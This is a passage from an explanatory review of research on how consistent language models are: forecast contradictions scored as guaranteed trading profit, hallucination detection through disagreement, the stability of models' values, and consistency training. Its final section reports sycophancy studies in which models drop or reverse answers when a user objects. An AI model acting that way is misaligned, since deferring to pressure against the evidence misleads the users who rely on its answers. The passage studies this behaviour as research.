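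The last relation in the table is generator-validator consistency. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, have a model respond to a request, then ask the same model whether its response is correct. A model that always says yes would pass this simple version, so they add randomness to the request or the follow-up question. For example, a tester could ask for a duller sentence half the time, so that the correct answer to the follow-up question is sometimes no. A failure isn't always a strict contradiction. A model contradicts itself if it gives a date and then calls the date wrong, but not if it writes a bad joke and then correctly rates it as bad.

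### Checks on tasks without known answers

Fluri and colleagues used the logic of metamorphic testing to find mistakes in decisions that people can't grade. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't affect who should win. Yet across 200,000 such positions, these changes moved Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The program ran without randomness, so the differences weren't run-to-run variation. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many of the large failures as random sampling did.

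They then tested two models that are now obsolete, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on forecasts, and took the median of several runs. The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A if B) × P(B) to equal P(B if A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks like this may keep exposing failures as models improve. However, the comparison with the other rows is unfair because the scoring differs. For negation, the violation is the distance between P(A) + P(not A) and 1, which must reach 20 percentage points to count. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 4 points is enough.

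To measure the effect of randomness, the researchers asked the same question four times instead of rewording it. Run-to-run variation accounted for less than 20% of the large paraphrase violations. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. This cut large negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, while violations of the paraphrase check and Bayes' rule rose slightly. Each rise came from about five sets of questions and could easily be chance, but there was no sign that better consistency on negation carried over to the other checks.

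In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

### Contradictions as guaranteed profit

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its negation, and a bettor uses these probabilities as prices for two contracts, each paying 1 if its outcome happens. A trader who sells the bettor both contracts collects 1.15. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader owes 1 and gains 0.15 either way. If the probabilities summed to less than 1, the trader would buy both contracts instead.

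Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews explains a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities don't fit any single probability distribution. A tester who searches all combinations of bets and finds no guaranteed profit has therefore ruled out every contradiction between those forecasts, not only the kinds on a list. Andrews measures a contradiction by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.075 here because the trader makes 0.15 on two contracts.

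At fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bet and make unlimited money. Paleka and colleagues instead treat each forecast as the opening price of an automated market maker, which changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the event happens and ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The violation score *V* is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For a forecast *p* and a forecast *q* for the negation,

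*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55, a trader can move the prices to about 0.526 and 0.474 and earn 0.023 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if this guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 produce.

The score is higher for errors near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 that an event will happen and 0.01 that it won't also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their score is 0.057. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second gives 1%, a much larger disagreement than between 50% and 60%. Profit also provides a common unit for different kinds of check, whereas Fluri and colleagues used separate scales.

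Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They used GPT-4o to turn these into logically related sets, for example by asking whether both of two events will occur. To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as ones about SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, they had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets whose logic was wrong. The forecasting model then answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

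o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites and 52% on questions from the news. Its failure rates for paraphrases were similar. These figures include every violation above the threshold, whether or not it would recur in another run.

### Separating lasting contradictions from chance

In the example, suppose each forecast varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the forecasts are independent, their variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A sum of 1.15 is therefore only about two standard deviations above 1. Even if a model's average forecasts were consistent, a tester who checked 500 pairs would expect about 17 violations at least this large.

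Repeating both questions ten times reduces the standard deviation of the average sum to 0.022. If the average is still 1.15, it is almost seven standard deviations above 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If it falls to 1.02, there is no evidence of a lasting contradiction. The tester should leave the original run out of the average, because they picked that pair for its unusually high sum.

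The same reasoning works for a whole set of questions. If the tester averages *K* runs of each forecast, the expected squared violation is

(μ*p* + μ*q* − 1)² + (σ*p*² + σ*q*²)/*K*

where μ*p* and μ*q* are the forecasts' long-run averages and σ*p* and σ*q* their standard deviations. More runs shrink the second term, which is due to chance, but don't affect the first.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues provide the figures for such a calculation in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They gave GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, web search and had it forecast 1,587 events and answer related questions that Claude Opus 4.7 had written. The last column of the table applies the formula to their results, an inference they don't draw.

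| Check | Squared violation, one run | Average of ten runs | Estimate for unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Partition | 0.224 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

By this estimate, chance accounted for about 85% of the squared negation violation but only about a quarter of the partition violation. The figures also imply that a single forecast typically varied by about 14 percentage points between runs. With that much noise, one sum of 1.15 would mean very little, because it would be less than one standard deviation from 1. A user who acts on a single pair of forecasts could still get a contradiction by chance, but averaging several runs would mostly remove it.

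One possible reason partition violations persist is that small biases add up. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found this in Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and asked about every label in several ways. Jev gave a single label an average probability of 0.38, about 5 points above the one third that any consistent set of answers must average, so the probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1.

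The probabilities a model gives to two opposite questions should sum to 1. Across the 480 pairs of opposite questions, Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues asked every question twice and estimated the noise floor at 0.013, so most of Jev's error was not noise.

They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and the result depended heavily on how they obtained its probabilities. When they read the probability of "yes" from the model's first token, the average violation was 0.293, and the model favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. When they asked it to write out a probability, the average violation fell to 0.122, and the errors were mostly "yes" to both.

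A lasting violation of the negation rule may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a problem with negation. Jev's probabilities for "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by an average of 0.060, about as much as its negation violation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to wording may explain some of what they measured. The answers still conflict, but a tester would need a matched paraphrase to know whether the word "not" was responsible.

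### How far the scores tracked forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared the violation scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from the news |
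|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An alternative violation score, which measures how many standard deviations the forecasts are from a consistent set, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

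These results come from eight models, most tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the individual correlations are imprecise. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the trading-profit score.

Some checks may correlate better with accuracy because a forecaster can't pass them by being vague. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. It fails both checks of conditional probability, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and one check on "either A or B". Those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

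Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit on particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile related forecasts, it removed every violation, but its Brier score got 4% worse. They also trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, but this model cut violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%.

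### Contradictions inside one text

Free text has no probabilities to add up, so the tester needs a scorer that can detect conflicting statements. One option is an inference classifier, a model that labels a pair of passages as entailment if the first makes the second definitely true, contradiction if the first makes the second definitely false, and neutral otherwise. Another is to ask a general language model whether the passages conflict.

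In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had a model write two sentences for the same place in a text, then asked a judge model whether the two conflicted. The method works entirely through prompts, so it can test a model that is only available through a provider, and it doesn't need to look up any facts. It compares two possible continuations, only one of which would appear in the finished text, so it would miss a conflict between, for example, the second paragraph and the ninth.

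*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, reports that the method had an F1 score of about 80% for detection and removed up to 89.5% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's output. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, was much worse at detecting contradictions. These models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

F1 combines recall, the share of real contradictions that a detector finds, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The score depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of contradictory pairs of statements and wrongly flags 5% of other pairs. If one pair in five is contradictory, its F1 is 80%. If one pair in twenty is contradictory, its F1 falls to 58% and more than half of its alarms are false. A long text produces more false alarms because each sentence is compared with every other. Forty sentences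 make 780 pairs, and this detector would flag about 39 of them even if the text had no contradictions.

People also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Li and colleagues had labels from 100 people for each of 100 of their texts. In one text, the first sentence says that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse, and the second says that routine screening has no impact on substance abuse prevention. Sixty people called this a contradiction, 37 called it neutral and 3 chose entailment, a fairly typical level of disagreement for the sample. Jev's top-rated label matched the reference label on 64% of all 160 texts, and Qwen's matched on 56%. The other 60 texts were medical questions with different labels, so these percentages don't measure contradiction detection alone. Still, a tester shouldn't treat a judge's verdict on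 a borderline pair as settled.

### Ambiguous questions, changed context and hedged answers

Two answers can appear to conflict because the question has more than one meaning. In one question from Paleka and colleagues' data, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the detailed rules count any landing up to 31 December 2030, almost a year later. A model could reasonably give a higher probability to a paraphrase based on the rules than to one based on the title. Testers can fix this by stating the dates and conditions in full and having people check the questions behind the largest violations first, since those questions are more likely to be faulty.

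Yuan and colleagues used a model to filter their related questions, then reviewed 50 of the approved sets for each kind of relation and found no errors. The true error rate could still be several percent, because if 5.8% of the sets were faulty, a sample of 50 would contain no faulty ones 5% of the time. An error rate that high matters when real contradictions are also rare.

Different answers can also be legitimate when the context changes. A forecast from January doesn't contradict one from April if news arrived in between, so the tester should ask related questions as of the same date. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The role may also affect how consistent the answers are. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which telling models to act as, for example,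 an economist or a biotechnology expert made their spending choices substantially less consistent.

Web search can also change the context, though less obviously. A model that searches separately for each question may find polls for one and an article about party politics for the other. Each forecast could be sensible given what the model found, yet the two can't both be right. For someone who relies on the whole system, the forecasts still contradict each other. A tester who wants to know whether the model reasons consistently should supply the same documents for both questions.

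Hedged answers cause the opposite problem, because they may never conflict. "Shakespeare may have visited Italy" is compatible with "Shakespeare may not have visited Italy". Using probabilities instead of hedges doesn't solve this by itself. Li and colleagues point out that a model that gave every label a probability of one third, and every negation two thirds, would pass all their checks even though its answers would contain no information about the text.

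To allow for hedging, the tester can count contradictions only among the pairs where the model gives definite answers, and report how many such pairs there are. Suppose one model gives definite answers on all 100 pairs and contradicts itself on 10, while another gives them on only 20 and contradicts itself on 4 of those. The second model has fewer contradictions but a higher rate, 20% instead of 10%. These rates are only fair to compare if the questions each model answered were equally difficult, so it is better to compare the models on the pairs where both gave definite answers.

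## What consistency says about truth, belief and values

When a model gives two different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the error rate. If two runs disagree on 30% of such questions, at least 15% of all answers are wrong. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Even so, researchers have used consistency to judge whether an answer is true, whether a model believes it, and whether a model has values at all.

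### Disagreement as a warning of error

Two older methods use disagreement to find hallucinations, which are false or made-up statements that a model presents as fact. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) sampled several more replies to the same prompt and checked each sentence of the original reply against them. Facts the model has learned well should appear in most of the samples, while invented details should vary.

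Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with answers that differ only in wording. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates

*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of an answer in group *c*, which a tester can estimate from the share of samples in that group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten that split into groups of six, three and one score 0.90. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. Both methods repeat the same prompt, so they miss any error that the model makes every time.

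Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tried to catch more errors by changing what comes before the question. They added a sentence on the same broad topic that has no bearing on the answer. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with the remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3), is

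C3 = 1 − *D*

where *D* is the distance between the model's distributions of answers with and without the added sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated it from 30 answers of each kind per question. They tested 16 models on six sets of questions and 10 more models on only one of the sets.

The table shows how well C3 and three alternatives separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 16 models. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

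| Test | C3 | Repeated runs | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

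Disagreement was a useful warning on most of these tests, and a far better one than the model's stated confidence. But C3's lead over repeating the question averaged only 0.04. On the statistics questions, C3 did worse than repetition for 4 of the 16 models. C3 tended to work better for larger models, scoring 0.79 for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and 0.49 for one with 8 billion.

C3 had a clearer advantage as an estimate of how often the model would be right. On SimpleQA, which was very hard for most of the models, its scores differed from the actual success rate by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 39 for agreement between repeated runs and 78 for stated confidence.

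It isn't obvious why C3 works this well, because a model that guessed evenly among four options both before and after the added sentence would get a perfect score. One possible explanation is sampling noise, which adds most to the measured distance when the answers are scattered. C3 may therefore partly measure the same run-to-run variation as the older methods.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a stable answer reflects the model's knowledge, but they also found that models answered some questions consistently and wrongly, especially among the statistics questions. They warn that C3 does not guarantee truth.

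### Errors that survive every wording

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) separate errors that persist across prompts from errors that appear with some prompts but not others. They use "prompt multiplicity" to mean that prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions. They measure it with ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers, and self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer on a given question.

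A question counts as prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 prompts, this means that at least 18 must lead to the same answer. The researchers then sort questions into three groups:

- Prompt-agnostic factuality: the answer is stable and right.
- Prompt-agnostic error: the answer is stable and wrong.
- Randomness: the answer depends on the prompt, even if the standard prompt happens to produce the right one.

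The two kinds of error need different remedies. In one example, a pregnant woman may have Lyme disease, and the right treatment is amoxicillin. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, so a doctor who asked twice might notice the problem. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline in every order, despite its known risks in pregnancy, so asking again would only have made the mistake look more credible.

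Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models, the newest from the Llama 3 family. The table shows results for two of them on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

| Test | Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 1.0 points | 21.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 0.8 points | 17.1% |
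| Med-HALT | Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Med-HALT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, the two models were almost equally accurate and their scores barely changed, yet one changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other. Across the models, accuracy on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA was typically 25 to 30%, but the models gave a stable right answer to only 15 to 20% of questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while many more of the errors on Med-HALT depended on the prompt.

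The last comparison is less secure because the researchers varied the prompts differently for the two benchmarks. They shuffled six worked examples at the start of the prompt for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT. Small models often favour an option because of its position, which could explain part of the randomness on Med-HALT. The researchers also picked each model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, the kind of rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate sensitivity. The three categories are therefore more useful than the exact shares.

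Some of the stable errors are also debatable. When asked for Americans who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi. The answer key lists Feynman and Albert Michelson, but Fermi, who was born in Italy, became a US citizen. The model made a clearer error when it named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but Parks's story is far better known. This stable answer probably reflects how often the popular version appeared in the training data, which is a reason not to treat stability as evidence of knowledge. Ganesh and colleagues describe only the model's behavior and make no claims about its knowledge.

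One study concludes that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency instead of correctness. It tested four such methods on three sets of questions and compared each method's average scores across 16 models. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, none of the methods separated right answers from wrong ones.

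The conclusion seems too strong, since 6 of the 8 comparisons on the other two tests found a difference between right and wrong answers. The tests also show only whether a difference exists, not how large it is. One method, called SelfCheck, asks the model whether its answer is correct, so its results are weak evidence about SelfCheckGPT, which samples more replies instead. This evidence and the results for C3 suggest that disagreement is a good warning sign for obscure facts, where guesses can vary widely, but a poor one for popular misconceptions, where many sources repeat the same mistake.

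A model can even be more consistent when it gives fewer right answers. In one test, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired, when the correct year was 1989. When the researchers added a search step that supplied passages from Wikipedia, only some paraphrases of the prompt retrieved a passage with the correct year, and the model corrected itself only for those. Its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 because it now answered correctly some of the time.

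### Do changing answers show that a model has no values?

Opinion questions have no answer key, so inconsistent answers to them don't prove an error, but some researchers argue that they show a model has no stable values to measure. Röttger and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, where a few models gave fairly inconsistent answers across paraphrases of a question and between its multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

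In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

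They also looked for values that a model might reveal through its decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models evaluated them. The researchers varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, the number of points on the rating scale, the role the model played (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), and whether it had to give reasons first. Of the 24 effects they measured, 14 were significant at the 5% level. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, but only on some values. It greatly changed the models' preference between long-term and short-term thinking but hardly affected their attitude to hierarchy.

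This is good evidence against describing a model's values from a single questionnaire, but weaker evidence that the models have no values. National averages differ much less than individual people do, so a shift larger than the gap between countries might still be small for one person. Some of the changes also alter the task. Comparing two letters is different from judging one alone, and people's judgements also differ between the two.

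Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared answers across four kinds of change: paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured inconsistency with a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, on which a complete reversal on a two-option question scores about 0.46 rather than 1.

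Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent on all four measures, but their consistency depended on the topic. The chat version of Llama 3 scored 0 for inconsistency on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Some of the variation on euthanasia could be reasonable, since a person can think it is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

Moore and colleagues also gave questions on controversial US topics to 165 people. Their answers to related questions had an average inconsistency of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.12 for its base version, which lacks the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. This comparison favours the models because the researchers could read a model's probabilities but recorded only a single choice from each person. A model close to 50/50 whose probabilities shifted slightly would score close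 to 0, while an equally undecided person could switch from yes to no and get the maximum score. Using probabilities may also explain why base models did so well, since a model that is close to 50/50 on everything looks perfectly consistent.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Moore and colleagues mostly changed the question and recorded whether the model was for or against something, while Khan and colleagues changed the answer format and recorded finer differences in ratings. A model could reliably support women's rights but rate the strength of its support inconsistently. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so neither study shows how stable current models are.

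In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models develop value systems of their own. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or a certain number in another. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time and in both orders. Its answers favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

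They see this as a sign that the ranking came from the test's design. But adding a neutral option changes the question, so a different answer doesn't show that the model is sensitive to equivalent prompts. A neutral option can also hide a slight leaning, much as temperature zero hides a change in probability that doesn't alter the top answer. Which format is more informative depends on the use. A chatbot asked for its opinion can decline to rank lives, but a system that allocates scarce ambulances may have to choose. The experiment does show that anyone who reports the forced ranking as the model's considered view should also mention that the model declines to rank countries when it can.

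### How people respond to changed instructions

If people's answers also shift when the instructions change, the same shifts in a model don't show that it lacks values. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions for judgement tasks, such as rating how offensive a comment is or naming the emotion in a text. They sampled 100 answers from each model for every combination of text and prompt. For two of the tasks, ten people labelled a smaller set of texts under each of ten versions of the instructions.

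Replacing the labels or changing their format shifted the answers of both people and models. Typos and reversing the order of the labels affected models more than people. This fits earlier work by Tjuatja and colleagues, which found that commercial models reacted to changes that had little effect on people's survey answers.

The human results are less precise than the model results. If half of all people would call a text offensive, the share in a random group of ten will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, so the comparison is more reliable across many texts than for any single one. The researchers also picked some of the instructions because those instructions had changed the models' answers the most, which could make people look steadier by comparison.

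These findings weaken part of the case that models lack stable values. Changing the number of points on a rating scale would probably change people's answers too, so the effect on models is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Reversing the order of the options is a better test, because people's answers depend less on it.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can train a model to give the same answer to every version of a question. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, did this without using the correct answers as training labels. They gave a model 4 to 15 versions of each question and treated its answer to more than half of them as correct, skipping questions without a majority answer. Training then made the majority answer more likely for every version. It also moved the model's probabilities on versions where it answered differently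 or less confidently towards its probabilities on the versions where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

They measured agreement as the chance that two different versions of a question get the same answer:

agreement = Σ *n*(*c*)(*n*(*c*) − 1)/[*V*(*V* − 1)]

where *V* is the number of versions and *n*(*c*) is the number that led to answer *c*.

Suppose that, before such training, a model answers ten yes/no questions, each worded in ten ways. It gets six of the questions right in seven versions, and the other four right in only three. Its accuracy is 54% and its agreement is 53%. If the training works perfectly, agreement rises to 100% and accuracy to 60%, but the model gets four questions wrong in every version. Before the training, rewording would have revealed doubt about all ten questions. Afterwards, nothing in the model's answers distinguishes the six it gets right from the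 four it gets wrong.

The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. F1 here measures how well the model's labels match the correct ones, averaged over the versions of the prompt.

| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9% | 77.0% |
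| ANLI R1 (whether one text follows from another) | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| ANLI R3 (a harder version) | 31.0 | 35.8 | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 42.4 | 41.7 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 47.5 | 56.5 | 66.9% | 78.5% |

The answers clearly improved on some datasets, such as HellaSwag. On ANLI R3 they mostly became more uniform, with agreement rising by 16 points and F1 by only 5. On WSC and WiC, agreement rose slightly while F1 fell. Both are among the datasets where the untrained model's majority answer was least reliable, so the training reinforced many wrong answers. A second small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had the same problem on WiC, where its agreement rose from 59% to 65% while its F1 fell from 35 to 30.

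Training on the majority answer alone raised average agreement by as much as the full method did, and it raised F1 by 8.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the full method. An earlier method, which pulled all the versions towards one another without taking a vote, raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly reduced agreement.

Hejabi and colleagues checked that the model hadn't learned to give the same answer to every question. On four datasets, including ANLI and a similar test called RTE, its internal representations of questions with different correct answers stayed at least as far apart as before training. When they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on others, F1 rose in 74 of 80 tests, which is the best evidence that the training did more than reinforce the majority answers.

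Even this doesn't prove that the model reasons better. It chose among the options by their probabilities, so practice on one dataset may have taught it to handle this kind of prompt in general. The researchers also used correct answers to decide which version of the trained model to keep, so the results partly depended on an answer key.

A fairer baseline would be the untrained model's majority vote, which gives every version of a question the same answer without any training. In the made-up example, voting alone would raise accuracy from 54% to 60%, and the original disagreement would still be available as a warning to the user. The untrained Qwen model's majority answers had an F1 of 59.5. That figure weights larger datasets more heavily, so it isn't directly comparable with the trained model's 56.5, but it suggests that voting could account for much of the gain.

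## Change in the course of a conversation

Most of the tests so far used single prompts, but people usually talk to a model over several turns, during which its answers can drift. A model may reverse an answer when the user objects, or stop following an earlier instruction. It may also depart from its assigned goal while working as an agent, carrying out a long task through a series of actions. Some changes are desirable, for example when the user supplies new evidence, so a test has to separate good changes from bad ones.

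### Controls for a conversation

By the tenth turn, the model's input is much longer than at the start and includes the model's own earlier replies. The user may also have revealed the task piece by piece, and may express disagreement in the latest message. Each of these factors could change an answer, so a test needs a separate control for each.

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same question, asked several times in new conversations | Variation without any earlier turns |
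| All the information from the conversation in a single prompt | The effect of spreading information over several turns |
| A neutral follow-up, such as "Please check again", in place of an objection | Changes that occur without disagreement |
| A filler conversation of equal length on an unrelated subject | The effect of length alone |

The tester should run every condition several times, in one of two ways. Replaying a fixed transcript and sampling only the last reply isolates the effect of the last message. Running the whole conversation again is closer to real use but noisier, since the earlier replies can also vary. Questions asked in the same conversation then form a cluster, so the tester can't count them as independent.

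### Reversing an answer when the user objects

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reversals, the FlipFlop experiment, on ten models. The model first answers a classification question. A simulated user then challenges the answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?", and the model responds. Software extracts the answer from both replies, counting a plain "yes" to the challenge as confirmation. If the second reply contains no clear answer, the simulated user asks for a final one. The tester calculates the share of answers that changed and the difference in accuracy between the first and final answers.

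Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. They changed 23.5% of answers when challenged with "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% when challenged with "I don't think so, are you sure?" These models are long obsolete, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also had no neutral follow-up, so it can't show how many answers would have changed if the user had simply asked the model to look again.

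A model can change many of its answers even when nobody has disagreed with it. Suppose it answers 100 yes/no questions. It always gives the same answer to 60 of them, but gives its preferred answer to the other 40 only 70% of the time. If the user says "Please check again" and the model works out every answer afresh, each of those 40 answers has a 42% chance of changing (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so about 17 will change. If 25 answers change after "I don't think that's right," a tester with no neutral condition would attribute all 25 to deference, although the objection added only about 8.

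Even those 8 could be due to chance. If 9 of the questions changed in both conditions, 16 changed only after the objection and 8 changed only after the neutral request, McNemar's test gives (16 − 8)²/(16 + 8) = 2.67, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. The tester would need more questions or repeated runs.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built a neutral control into a test of eleven commercial models. They replay a question and the model's own answer, add one line from the user, and ask for the answer again. The control deletes the user's line and keeps everything else identical. The effect of the line is

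effect = share of answers that change with the line − share that change without it

averaged over the questions. Without the line, models mostly kept their answers more often than fresh draws would have, but the control rate wasn't always small. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection at all.

In the main test, the model read 240 short stories and judged whether an action in each was wrong or acceptable. In some runs the user stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence, and in others the user mildly challenged the answer without offering a verdict. The table shows the effects in percentage points for four models.

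| Model | Opposing opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

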